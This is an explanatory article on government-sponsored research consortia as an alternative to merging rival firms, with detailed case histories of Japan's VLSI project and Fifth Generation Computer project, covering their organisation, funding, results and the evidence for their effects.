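# Government-convened research consortia as an alternative to merging rival firms

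## How a research consortium differs from a merger

In a research consortium, competing firms pay for and share some research but keep separate ownership, products and customers. A merger joins the firms under one owner and ends competition between them in both research and products. Governments that want a national industry to catch up with a foreign one, or to stay ahead of it, have tried both. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five computer and chip makers into a common research project in 1976. In 1987, the US Department of Defense began paying about half the costs of Sematech, a consortium of 14 American chipmakers. More recently, companies that train the most capable AI models have begun to discuss which parts of their work they could share.

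### Why rivals neglect some research and repeat the rest

A firm that pays for research rarely collects the whole benefit. Customers get some of it through better or cheaper products, and other firms get some by copying the product, hiring the researchers or reading the patent. Economists use the word spillover for the benefit that other firms get without paying for the research. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites an estimate by Bernstein and Nadiri that in 1981 the return to society on research in chemicals and non-electrical machinery was about double the return to the firm that paid for it, and in scientific instruments about ten times the firm's return.

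When a firm decides what research to fund, it counts only its own return, so work that others can easily copy gets too little money. The problem is worse when the copier is a direct competitor, because the research then strengthens a rival for the same customers. A firm that expects to copy its rivals also loses little by doing no research of its own. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that most knowledge about chip production stays inside the firm that gained it, while a significant fraction reaches others.

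If one firm solves a problem and keeps the answer secret, its rivals have to duplicate the work. Selling them the answer is hard because, as Katz and Ordover point out, a buyer cannot judge what knowledge is worth before seeing it, and cannot hand it back afterwards.

Some duplication of research among rival firms is useful, because when nobody knows which approach will work, several attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows this with a simple probability model, but also finds that competing firms can duplicate far more than the uncertainty justifies. A consortium that puts every member behind a single approach therefore saves money but increases the risk that the research fails.

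One firm's research can teach its rivals something, but it can also harm them by taking their sales. Katz and Ordover call it "simple-minded" to think that both problems shrink once firms agree in advance to split the cost and share the results. If the harm to rivals outweighs what they learn, firms that plan research together to serve their joint profit will choose to do less of it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, measured knowledge spillovers and lost sales across US firms and found that the spillovers dominate. That result is for firms in general, though, and the members of a consortium may be unusually close competitors.

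### From exchanging information to merging

Firms can pool research to very different degrees. The table gives the usual terms of each arrangement, from the least pooling to the most, though a contract can change almost any of these terms.

| Arrangement | Who owns the results | Who employs the researchers | What stays secret | Competition in products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Each firm owns its own and lets the others use some | Each firm | Everything outside the agreement | Continues |
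| Shared funding of work in each firm's laboratory | The firm that did the work, or the consortium | Each firm | Each laboratory's methods and its other projects | Continues |
| Joint laboratory | Usually the consortium, which licenses its members | Member firms, which lend staff; sometimes the consortium too | Product designs, and whatever the lent staff hold back | Continues |
| Independent institute selling shared programmes | Usually the institute; paying firms get rights of use | The institute, alongside lent staff | Each firm's product work and its private contracts with the institute | Continues |
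| Joint company | The company | The company | The owners' other businesses | The company sells its own product; its owners may buy from it or compete with it |
| Merger | The merged firm | The merged firm | Nothing between the former rivals | Ends between them |

An exchange of information can be as simple as a tour of a rival's factory. More formally, firms can sign a royalty-free cross-licence, which lets each use the other's future results but doesn't share the cost of the research. Firms then don't have to repeat work a rival has finished, but the agreement does little to get neglected research funded, since each firm can still wait for the other to pay for it.

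With shared funding, the members divide a programme into tasks, and each does its share in its own laboratories. Much research that looks joint from outside is done this way. Even in Japan's 1976 project, famous for its common laboratory, the members did most of the research in their own laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*. Firms can also fund research at universities, as American chipmakers did when their trade association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982.

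Patent ownership matters a good deal in a consortium. Before 1990, the Japanese government required many patents from the consortia it sponsored to go to the consortium rather than to the firm whose staff made the invention. Branstetter and Sakakibara note in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* that this created a moral hazard, presumably because a firm that will not own a patent has reason to save its best ideas for its own laboratory.

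A joint laboratory is a single site where researchers from rival firms work side by side. Most are on loan from a member firm for a fixed term, and they return with what they have learned, including from failed attempts that never reach a report. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, distinguishes consortia that exist to share costs from those that exist to share skills. In the latter, firms with different abilities join to learn from one another, and the process matters as much as the result. She adds that Japan had a local reason to be interested in consortia, because researchers at large Japanese companies seldom changed employers and so did not carry knowledge between firms as researchers in the United States did.

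Working in the same building does not ensure that researchers from rival firms will talk to each other. William Spencer, a former head of Sematech, recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. Each member also chooses which researchers to lend, and its strongest are the hardest to spare.

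IMEC, an independent chip research institute in Leuven, Belgium, runs its own laboratories and sells companies places in its programmes. It does not make chips for the mass market, so its customers need not fear it as a rival. A programme can continue when a customer leaves.

A joint company differs from a research consortium because it makes and sells its own product. One example is Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that several large companies founded in 2022. Its owners profit through their shares if it succeeds, whether or not they use its research. Sematech was clearly a consortium. Its by-laws barred it from selling chips, and its members could spend what they liked on their own research, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996).

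A merger differs from a consortium mainly in adding the power to make people share. A consortium depends on a contract, and a partner can sign it and still hold back. Ferrett and Poyago-Theotoky include this difference in an economic model where two rivals choose between merging and forming a joint research venture. Only the venture runs the risk that its contract will fail to enforce sharing. Merging removes that risk but leaves one fewer competitor.

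A firm that buys a rival may not get its research, because, as Sakakibara observes, research ability belongs to individuals, who can resign and leave the buyer with an "empty shell". The distinction between a consortium and a merger is also not sharp. *Joint Ventures*, an antitrust text, notes that a collaboration can combine the partners' resources in a line of business so completely that its effect on competition should be assessed like a merger's.

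### What counts as precompetitive

Consortium members commonly call their shared work "precompetitive research", meaning research whose results several rivals can use without giving up what distinguishes their products.

A factory makes hundreds of identical chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines cover the wafer with a film of material and then a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, a chemical bath dissolves either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, first to form the transistors (the switches that do the computing) and then to lay the metal wiring above them. Finally, it tests the chips to find the yield, the share that work, and cuts the wafer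 apart.

A process node is one generation of this technology. Each node is named after a size, such as 2 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), but that size no longer matches anything on the chip. In an industry roadmap's projections for the 2 nm generation, transistor gates repeat every 45 nm and the tightest wires every 20 nm. Firms also label their nodes differently, so one company's "10 nm" chips may have less densely packed transistors than another's.

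Chipmakers appear often in the history of consortia because new nodes are expensive. Spencer put the price of a new chip factory in 1985 at about a billion dollars. *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?*, which uses estimates for 2003, described research costs as rising at a rate no single company could sustain. Most chipmakers later gave up on the newest nodes, though TSMC, Samsung and Intel continued to develop their own.

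Two chipmakers that buy the same lithography machine both gain if it prints finer lines or breaks down less often. Neither loses an advantage over the other, since both were going to buy it anyway, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of testing and improving it. But a firm with a better process recipe will not bring it to a joint laboratory. The recipe is the exact order of hundreds of steps, with the temperature, gas mixture and duration of each, and a firm develops it through long trial and error. Suppose that a wafer holds 500 chips and costs both firms the same to process. If the firm with the better recipe has a yield of 80 percent, it gets 400 working chips from each wafer. If its rival has a yield of 60 percent, it gets 300, so each working chip costs the rival a third more. The better recipe may account for all of the first firm's profit.

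Different firms draw the line between machine and recipe in different places. Nikon, Canon and ASML make lithography machines, so they compete on the machine's design. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, found the same pattern in drug research, where toolmakers compete intensely over tools that pharmaceutical companies regard as common inputs. They also found no generally accepted definition of "precompetitive." In their account, an industry chooses the boundary, and drug companies have been moving it outward to include more research. One proposal, Arch2POCM, would have treated everything up to the second phase of clinical trials as precompetitive.

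Firms sometimes share research they could have competed on to stop anyone else from owning the results. In 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up the SNP Consortium to map common variations in human DNA. The consortium published its data without giving members early access, and it arranged its filings so that nobody could patent the variations. Members could still patent the tests and treatments they developed from the map. Each gave up a possible advantage over the others in return for protection against having to pay a rival to use the variations.

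Precompetitive research does not have to be basic or far from the market. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, which looks back at earlier consortia, reports that about 80 percent of Sematech's research funds went to projects that aimed at usable results within one to three years. Members could still share those results because they concerned equipment that every member bought. Firms will tend to disagree about whether a problem is precompetitive when one of them has already solved it, because that firm could lose its lead by pooling the solution, while the firms behind it can only gain.

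### What a government adds

Firms can form a consortium without any government, and many do. A government's most obvious contribution is money, but whether it should pay depends on the consortium's purpose. Irwin and Klenow distinguish two. If the aim is to commit members to research with high spillovers, each firm is tempted to stay out and let the others pay, so a subsidy helps hold the group together. If the aim is only to stop members from duplicating research, they save money by joining and should need no subsidy. Members' research spending should rise under the first purpose and can fall under the second.

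One weakness of subsidizing individual firms is that they relabel ordinary spending as research. Katz and Ordover cite a study of the American research tax credit of 1981 in which firms reported a much larger increase on their tax forms than in a business survey. Japan tied much of its support to cooperation instead. After a law of 1961 created a legal form for research associations, subsidies to single companies shrank considerably, and Sakakibara writes that firms had to form consortia to receive significant sums. Members of an association could also write off three-quarters of the cost of experimental equipment in three years, according to Hane (1990), in *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*. By May 1988 firms had formed 107 such associations, which shows that the incentive worked, but the members of an association formed to collect a subsidy may share very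 little.

A government can also bring rival firms together when no competitor could. Firms are suspicious of an invitation from a rival, and executives told Sakakibara that the mere existence of a private partnership can reveal to competitors where a firm's research is heading. The National Academies report that observers of Japan's later joint laboratories credited the neutral site and the focus on basic research for frank discussions that were rare among researchers from competing companies. As the firms came to trust one another, government direction declined.

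Rivals who meet to plan research could use the same meeting to fix prices, so such meetings draw scrutiny under competition law. From 1984 the United States reduced the legal risk for research ventures that notified the authorities. Calling the work precompetitive gives no protection in itself, and Contreras and Vertinsky could find no American antitrust statute, guideline or court decision that defines the word.

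It remains unclear whether pooling research without merging produces progress that the members share, and how much it reduces competition. If members compete hard on price, most of the savings from a joint advance go to their customers, and members who foresee this have less reason to invest. Weaker competition lets members keep more of the gain but leaves less for the public. Evaluating a consortium also means comparing its results with what would have happened without it, since the firms might have made the same advance separately or licensed it from whichever firm made it first.

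## Japan's VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

In March 1976, five Japanese electronics companies founded the VLSI Technology Research Association, a consortium with four years to work out how to make a new generation of chips. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which at the time meant fitting about a million transistors on a chip. The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, all of which made both chips and computers. MITI was already subsidizing other research associations, about forty in all, but none of them had a joint laboratory, according to the management scholar Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*. (He is not the Sakakibara who wrote *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*.)

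### The threat from IBM

In the spring of 1974, MITI, the state telephone company NTT and Japan's computer makers received an unsigned document of 40 to 50 pages. It warned that IBM was planning a line of computers called Future System, whose memory chips would each hold a megabit, about a million bits. Japanese firms were then starting work on chips that held 16 kilobits, one sixty-fourth as much.

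According to *超LSI国家プロジェクト* (The VLSI National Project), a history by former Mitsubishi Electric employee Tanimitsu, the document came from IBM's defence against Telex, an American firm that had accused it of breaking antitrust law. IBM had to describe its plans, and some of that material leaked. Toshio Ikeda, who had built up Fujitsu's computer business, obtained it through contacts in the United States. He and two research managers at NTT posted a summary anonymously to alert the industry.

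IBM held 62 percent of the world computer market, while Japan's six computer makers together held just over 3 percent. IBM spent about 300 billion yen a year on research, twelve times as much as Fujitsu, the leading Japanese maker. Okuyama (奥山), a chip executive, calculates that Japan would have reached the one-megabit chip in 1988 if each generation of memory chip had taken three years. According to a leaked plan, IBM intended to reach it in 1980.

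Japan was also about to give up its protection against IBM. In 1971 the government had promised to open the computer industry to foreign investment and imports within five years, and it scheduled both for December 1975. MITI had tried to prepare by pairing the six makers and paying the pairs to build rivals to IBM's existing machines, at a cost of 57 billion yen by 1975. Sakakibara reports that the partners barely cooperated in production or sales, and that Hitachi and Fujitsu were often in conflict.

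IBM never turned Future System into a product, but the Japanese learned that only later.

### How rivals came to share a laboratory

The computer makers estimated that building a rival to Future System would cost about 300 billion yen, and they wanted the government to pay half. A MITI official named Okabe narrowed the request to the computer's chips. The firms would develop chip technology together and then compete on the computers that used it. He also wanted a single programme instead of separate subsidies for each group, because the work was difficult and expensive and Japan needed the chips by about 1979.

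Accounts differ on who first proposed a joint laboratory. Sakakibara credits the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which thought Japan had too many computer makers. The National Academies trace the idea to MITI's electronics division and the heads of its Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government research institute. Neither credits the firms. They wanted the laboratory to be as small as possible and to do only basic research, with most of the work done at their own sites. They also wanted to develop memory chips of 64 to 128 kilobits, which they could soon sell. MITI argued that public money should pay for something riskier and further off, and insisted on chips of one or two megabits.

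Tanimitsu writes that the outcome was close to what MITI wanted. The target was a one-megabit chip, and the joint laboratory was given several lines of research. But the firms did not lose the argument over the joint laboratory's size, because they kept most of the staff at their own group laboratories.

MITI left out Oki, the sixth computer maker, which was in financial difficulty and had given up developing its own large computers. The ministry had planned to leave out Mitsubishi Electric as well. Mitsubishi's president went to the ministry day after day to ask for a place, which suggests that a weaker firm feared exclusion more than sharing research with its rivals.

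### The organisation

The association's seven members were the five firms and two companies that the firms had set up for joint development. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi owned Computer Development Laboratories (CDL). NEC and Toshiba owned NEC-Toshiba Information Systems (NTIS). CDL and NTIS each ran a "group laboratory" alongside the five firms' joint laboratory. Tanimitsu gives the staff numbers.

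| | Joint laboratory | CDL | NTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms taking part | All five | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi | NEC, Toshiba |
| Type of work | Basic methods useful to every member | Applied work towards denser chips | Applied work towards more precise chips |
| Staff in the first year | 54 | 65 | 186 |
| Staff at full strength | 100 | 400 | 370 |

At full strength, the joint laboratory had about a ninth of the project's staff. The group laboratories were also less collective than their name suggests. Their staff worked at sites scattered among the parent companies, and Sakakibara found little exchange of information between the sites.

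The presidents of the five firms sat on the association's board, which met two or three times a year and decided little. A committee of their vice presidents and managing directors met monthly and made the final decisions. Below it, one committee of department managers handled administration, and another chose research topics and divided the money and staff among those topics.

Two outsiders ran the project from day to day. Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, was managing director. Yasuo Tarui, a pioneer of Japanese semiconductor research, came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory to head the joint laboratory. Tarui had full authority over the research, and Nebashi did not intervene in it.

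The firms took about half a year to agree on a site. They chose a wing of NEC's central research laboratories in Kawasaki, which was close to most of their own laboratories and had an empty floor of the right size. Some of the other firms objected that it was not neutral ground.

Tarui divided the joint laboratory into six teams. Researchers from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each led a team on lithography. A government researcher led the team on silicon crystals, a Mitsubishi researcher led the team on processing, and an NEC researcher led the team on testing and devices. Most members of each team came from its leader's company, but every team included researchers from other firms.

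### Handling distrust

Many of the engineers who planned the laboratory cared more about beating one another than about catching IBM. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, some hoped mainly to use the subsidy to buy machines their employers could not afford, test them, and take the results back to their own companies. None of the firms wanted to reveal its process recipes.

Tarui answered that the research would be "basic and common". He told them that because it was basic, nobody needed to bring existing know-how, and that every firm could use the results. Choosing the topics still took about a year, and Nebashi recalled that the meetings looked like quarrels, with no one hiding their hostility or self-interest.

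Tarui, not the firms, chose which engineers to borrow. He began with about 20 he knew personally, added others based on their published work and reputations, and asked the firms for them by name. The four-year limit helped, since a firm knew it would get its people back. But the National Academies report that close observers thought the short-term aim of catching up with IBM made it hard to attract the best researchers. Sakakibara and Tanimitsu rely heavily on participants, who may have been generous about their colleagues.

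Researchers on loan from the firms could have worried that a long absence would harm their careers. Nebashi left their evaluation to their employers, partly to save work and partly so that the researchers would not feel cut off. Tarui deliberately included problems that no team could solve alone. The warping of silicon wafers, for instance, affected the people designing lithography machines as much as those who heated the wafers or grew the crystals. The teams opened their rooms to one another every Saturday, and about 40 researchers at a time met once or twice a month to discuss results.

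Nebashi drank with the researchers in the evenings to find out what they were unhappy about. NEC did not allow alcohol in the building, so he turned his office into a bar. One participant called his approach "management by whisky". When the project ended, all the secondees went back to their companies, and the firms divided the expensive equipment without a dispute. IBM's Japanese subsidiary then hired Nebashi as an executive.

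Patents give some measure of how much the researchers worked together. The association applied for more than 1,000, and Sakakibara reports that 58 percent of the applications named one inventor, 25 percent named colleagues from the same firm, and 16 percent named people from different firms. About two in five of the joint inventions therefore involved more than one firm, a high proportion for engineers who had arrived determined not to share what they knew.

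About half of the patent applications came from the joint laboratory, which had a much smaller staff than the group laboratories. The joint laboratory may have been unusually productive, or the group laboratories may have kept more of what they learned secret.

### Who paid

The project cost about 70 billion yen over four years, or $288 million at the exchange rate Sakakibara uses. He and Tanimitsu put the government's contribution at 30 billion yen. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, puts it at 29 billion, and a slide from Japan's Cabinet Office, *日本の産学官連携の成功事例* (A Success in Japanese Industry-Academia-Government Cooperation), puts it at 40 percent of the budget.

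Tanimitsu writes that each of the five firms paid about 8 billion yen. Their combined 40 billion and the government's 30 billion account for the whole budget. MITI had asked the finance ministry to cover only half of it. The National Academies say the government paid 60 percent, but that is almost certainly the firms' share, attributed to the government by mistake.

Sakakibara describes the subsidy as an interest-free loan, and the National Academies add that the firms had to repay it once they made profits on the technology. The firms therefore had interest-free use of the money for several years and were protected if the research failed. If the technology did well, the subsidy would cost the government much less than 30 billion yen.

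The budget averaged $72 million a year, an amount that the chairman of Texas Instruments said his company could and did spend alone. But the money had a large effect inside at least one member, Mitsubishi. Its directors had mostly come up through heavy electrical equipment, and they hesitated to buy chipmaking machines that cost ten times as much as the machine tools they knew. Tanimitsu found that a purchase of 10 million yen normally needed approval from head office, but under the project junior managers in their twenties could order machines for more than 100 million yen. His former colleagues believed that the company would not have bought the machines otherwise. Mitsubishi was thought to be among the weaker of the five firms in chips, so the stronger ones may have needed less encouragement to invest.

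Some of the benefit went to American competitors. By one estimate that Sakakibara cites, the project spent a quarter to a third of its funds on equipment from American manufacturers.

### What the laboratory worked on

The finest lines on Japanese chips in the mid-1970s were 3 to 5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). A megabit chip needed lines of about one micron or less, and ordinary lithography could not print them reliably.

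A beam of electrons steered by a computer can draw finer lines. An electron-beam machine can draw a circuit directly onto a wafer, but this is too slow for mass production. It is more useful for making the mask, the master pattern through which a lithography machine shines light. A stepper projects light through a mask drawn about ten times larger than the circuit, and a lens shrinks the image onto a small area of the wafer. The stepper then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface.

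Each of the three lithography teams developed its own electron-beam machine. They spent the first two years on experimental models, compared what had worked, and used the results to build a second set. By 1980 they had three kinds of machine that could quickly draw lines of a micron or less. The laboratory worked on steppers with equipment makers, including the company now called Nikon.

The crystal team studied the tiny defects that formed when factories heated silicon, and traced them to carbon and oxygen in the crystal. It also found that wafers warped when the oxygen or the heat was uneven. Other researchers built equipment that etched wafers with electrically charged gas instead of liquid chemicals, and a laser scanner that found faults in chips.

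Few of these ideas were new. Koyama (2007), in *可変面積型超LSI用電子ビーム露光装置について* (On a Variable-Area Electron-Beam Exposure System for VLSI), describes electron-beam lithography work at a Japanese research institute and notes that IBM and Bell Laboratories were developing the technology too. Tarui thought proving a fundamental idea took five to ten years, and his laboratory reached full staff only halfway through its four years. He therefore set out to test and improve existing ideas, work that a hundred engineers can usefully do together.

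Silicon was an easy subject to share because all five firms bought their wafers from outside suppliers and had no secret crystal-growing methods to protect.

Equipment was harder, since a chipmaker's know-how can end up inside the machines it orders. Before the project, firms gave suppliers vague instructions to avoid revealing their plans. A supplier that worked closely with one customer could be unable to sell the resulting machine to anyone else, because it contained that customer's secrets. Japanese suppliers were also too small to risk developing equipment for megabit chips alone. The project paid for their prototypes, and about 50 suppliers could now deal with the five firms as one customer. One supplier told an interviewer that the chipmakers had finally explained clearly what they needed. NEC's president agreed at the start that the know-how in these machines would be open, so the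 suppliers could sell them to anyone, including foreign chipmakers.

The five firms had little reason to share memory-chip designs. A firm's design affected how small, fast and cheap its chips were, and if all five had used the same design, they would have competed on little except manufacturing and price. The joint laboratory left out design work close to actual products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Tarui's device team studied how to fit a memory cell into the smallest space, but only as a general problem.

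### Did it cause Japan's lead in memory chips?

Japanese firms overtook American ones within a few years of the project's end. According to a 1987 US Defense Department report that Tanimitsu summarizes, the American share of the world semiconductor market fell from almost 60 percent in 1975 to just under 45 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from 20 percent to just over 45 percent. Japan's strength was in DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working memory. The Computer History Museum's *1978* entry on storage research credits the project with giving Japan the lead in 64-kilobit and larger DRAM chips, and the Cabinet Office says it contributed to Japan's leading market share in the late 1980s.

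The evidence is better for equipment. Sakakibara reports that foreign machines made up 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market in the project's first years and about 50 percent in 1980. Tanimitsu reproduces a ranking of the world's ten largest makers of chip equipment, which included one Japanese firm in 1980 and five in 1990, with Tokyo Electron and Nikon at the top. By 1997, Japanese companies also produced about 80 percent of the world's silicon crystal for chips. The joint laboratory had concentrated on equipment and silicon crystal.

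The project was only partly responsible even for Japan's dominance in steppers, which Tanimitsu attributes to it. The American company GCA sold the first stepper in 1978 and had about 90 percent of the world market in the early 1980s, according to the SEAJ Journal (2012), published by Japan's association of equipment makers. Nikon and Canon overtook GCA after the joint laboratory had closed. They had learned a good deal there, but they still had to make better machines than a company with a long head start.

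The firms also learned from one another. Participants told Tanimitsu that they could finally see how their own technology compared with their rivals', which they had previously had to guess from conferences and journals. An engineer would mention in passing how his company had solved a problem, and someone from another company would recognize the answer he had been looking for. This probably helped the weaker firms most. Engineers could also get money more easily from cautious directors, who were more willing to invest when they heard that competitors were doing the same.

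The joint laboratory was useful, but most of the project's researchers never worked there. The group laboratories and the firms' own product divisions did the applied development that turned a better process into a memory chip. The firms were building chip businesses anyway, and nobody can say how much later they would have reached the same point without the project.

NTT's parallel programme makes the question even harder to answer. In February 1975, a year before the association was formed, NTT signed a development agreement with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Shimura, in *IBM's Future System and NTT's Response*, gives the programme's budget as 20 billion yen over three years, and Tanimitsu reports that a second phase of the same size was planned. NTT set the specifications, and each firm developed its own chips to meet them. MITI persuaded NTT to coordinate its computer chip work with the new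 project, and officials planned to end the separate agreement, but NTT continued to sponsor chip research alongside MITI's.

NTT's programme first aimed to develop a 64-kilobit memory chip, the generation with which Japan took the lead. MITI had rejected that chip as a near-term target too easy for the association. Three of the five firms therefore had another sponsor, with a large budget, for the product that people later credited to the VLSI project.

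In *Divided Sun* (1995), Callon examines this project and three other Japanese technology consortia, and argues that firms that appeared to cooperate were often in fierce conflict. In MITI's supercomputer consortium, engineers from NEC and Hitachi who came to work at Fujitsu were not allowed on the company bus, in case they overheard something. According to *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), Callon argues that the VLSI project was the only one of the four that could count as even a partial success. He attributes this mainly to timing, because MITI offered large subsidies when the firms were short of money and afraid of IBM. By the 1980s they saw one another as their main competitors, and the same offer would have been less persuasive.

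Callon's explanation fits the firms' behaviour in 1975, when they accepted a laboratory they had not wanted. It does not show that the laboratory achieved little once it opened. The cross-company patents and the growth of the toolmakers are hard to explain if the cooperation was only for show. But this evidence falls well short of showing that the project caused Japan's lead in memory chips. The project more likely sped up an advance already under way, by giving all five firms better equipment and silicon and bringing weaker members such as Mitsubishi closer to the rest.

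The people involved were slow to claim success in public. American chipmakers had attacked the project as unfair, and in January 1980 MITI offered to license all its patents to them. Tanimitsu thinks the trade dispute made it unwise to boast. Nebashi did not call the project a success until a reunion in 1990, when he reasoned that he had never heard anyone say it had failed. Americans mostly assumed it had succeeded, and that success became one of the arguments for Sematech.

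The joint laboratory closed on schedule in March 1980, while the two group laboratories continued until 1986. According to a veteran's account published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, American pressure kept MITI from starting another semiconductor device project for 16 years. The National Academies report virtually no collaboration in the industry during the 1980s. Japan's chipmakers were most successful in that decade, after their engineers had returned to separate laboratories.

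## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982 to 1995

In April 1982, two years after the VLSI joint laboratory closed, MITI brought researchers from rival computer makers into another laboratory, this time in Tokyo, and gave them ten years to develop a computer that could reason. The chipmakers of 1976 had known roughly what they needed because they believed IBM was about to build it. The Fifth Generation project had no such rival machine to match, and most of the firms that supplied its researchers were never sure they wanted the computer.

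### The plan

Earlier generations of computers were named for their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then VLSI chips. MITI's planners defined the fifth generation by what it would do. They wanted a machine that could understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain how it reached its conclusions, according to Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*.

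Planning began in 1979, and the committee and its subgroups held more than a hundred meetings before settling on a design. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces a history written later by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. According to Furukawa, the planners thought Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones, and they wanted the next national project to take more risk and contribute to world science.

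The committee chose to pursue parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, and "knowledge information processing", which meant drawing conclusions from a large store of facts and rules. Most computers at the time had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another. The committee set a target of about a thousand processors that could together make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one use of a rule.

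The project had three stages, and MITI later added a year to the last one. Furukawa gives the budgets.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982 to 1984 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985 to 1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989 to 1991 | A complete prototype | 21 |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

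### How a logic program works

An ordinary program tells a computer what to do, step by step. A logic program gives it facts and rules, and the computer works out an answer from them. This rule takes two lines:

> X is a grandparent of Z if
> X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose the program also contains a list of parents and their children, and a user asks for Ann's grandchildren. The computer substitutes Ann for X and looks up her children. If she has three, it has three searches to do, one for the children of each. None of these searches depends on the result of another, so three processors could do them at the same time. A larger problem might split into thousands of searches and keep a thousand processors busy.

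The researchers started with Prolog, an existing logic programming language, which follows one branch of a search to the end before going back to try the next. Furukawa calls this lack of concurrency a serious problem, and the team looked for a replacement. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, designed the language GHC, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1.

Each rule in KL1 begins with a test, called a guard. When several rules might apply, the computer checks their guards, commits to one rule that passes and permanently discards the others. It can then run the steps of the chosen rule in parallel, and a step that needs a value waits until another step supplies it. Because the other rules are discarded, KL1, unlike Prolog, does not search every possibility automatically. To find all of Ann's grandchildren, a programmer has to write instructions that go through her children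 and start a search for each child's children.

KL1 was therefore less purely logical than the language the planners had in mind, but it let one group design machines to run KL1 while another wrote software in it.

### What the project built

The researchers first built PSI, a workstation that ran an extended version of Prolog. They then built an experimental parallel machine, followed by five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) that together had just over a thousand processors.

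The official review committee (電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会) published the measured speeds in March 1993 in its *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト最終評価報告書* (Final Evaluation Report on the Fifth Generation Computer Project). A PIM with 512 processors peaked at 156 million LIPS, and a different model with 256 processors reached 153 million. The committee said this was about 100 times the speed of a large general-purpose computer and the fastest in the world. That comparison covers only logical inference, the one task engineers had designed the PIMs to do.

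The committee judged that the project had well exceeded its target, but it compared the result only with the lower figure of 100 million. The machines reached less than a sixth of the upper figure, which Furukawa expected a large cabinet of processors to reach by about 2000. The project also did not build a single machine with a thousand processors. The three largest machines shown at the final conference in June 1992 had 256 each, according to Ray, and MITI extended the project partly to get closer to a thousand.

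The software was more impressive. The programmers wrote PIMOS, the operating system, almost entirely in KL1, which countered the common objection that logic languages could not manage a computer's constantly changing state. They finished the first version, about 44,000 lines of code, about six months after the experimental parallel machine was ready.

The researchers also developed roughly 20 trial applications. One, a theorem prover, settled some open questions in group theory, a branch of algebra, and ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one. An electronic circuit simulator ran 166 times faster on 256 processors, although the problem did not divide neatly into parallel parts. A legal program combined statutes with past judgments to suggest which laws might apply to a new case. Its first reasoning module took about nine months of one person's work.

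These speed-ups are good evidence that logic programs can use many processors efficiently, but much weaker evidence that the project built a computer that reasons as its planners promised. The researchers found that understanding speech and images would take an enormous amount of background knowledge, and they dropped both halfway through the project. They continued to work on written language but never built the intelligent interface in the original plan.

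### A laboratory of borrowed researchers

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) ran the project, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as director of research. Eight firms lent it researchers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. The group again included Oki, which MITI had left out of the VLSI project.

ICOT had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990. Ray reports that 184 worked there in the first ten years, all of them under 35. The firms lent people near the start of their careers, and the government paid for them. These researchers probably had little say over product plans, and their employers could spare them more easily than senior staff.

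An evaluator in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* gives the usual assignment as three years. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, put it at about four and add that most of the key people stayed on, while some left on time.

Haridi and Sundström thought ICOT had compromised between keeping its trained people, which was best for the science, and regularly sending experienced people back and training new ones, which was best for the member firms. The VLSI project had not faced this choice, because everyone returned to their employers after four years.

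The best account of what the secondees gained comes from *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) by Tick, an American computer scientist who worked at ICOT for a year. He found that engineers from different companies talked to one another, used electronic mail, worked with university groups and published their results abroad, none of which was normal in Japanese companies in the early 1980s. An unusually high share earned doctorates from their work, and several became professors. They also learned to manage research groups and to deal with MITI.

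Some researchers did not return permanently to the firms that had lent them to ICOT. Tick writes that several moved to other companies or to universities, which he thinks surprised some of the firms. ICOT was not the only reason, since lifetime employment was weakening in Japan anyway. But a firm that lends a talented young engineer to a joint laboratory gives that engineer a chance to meet other employers.

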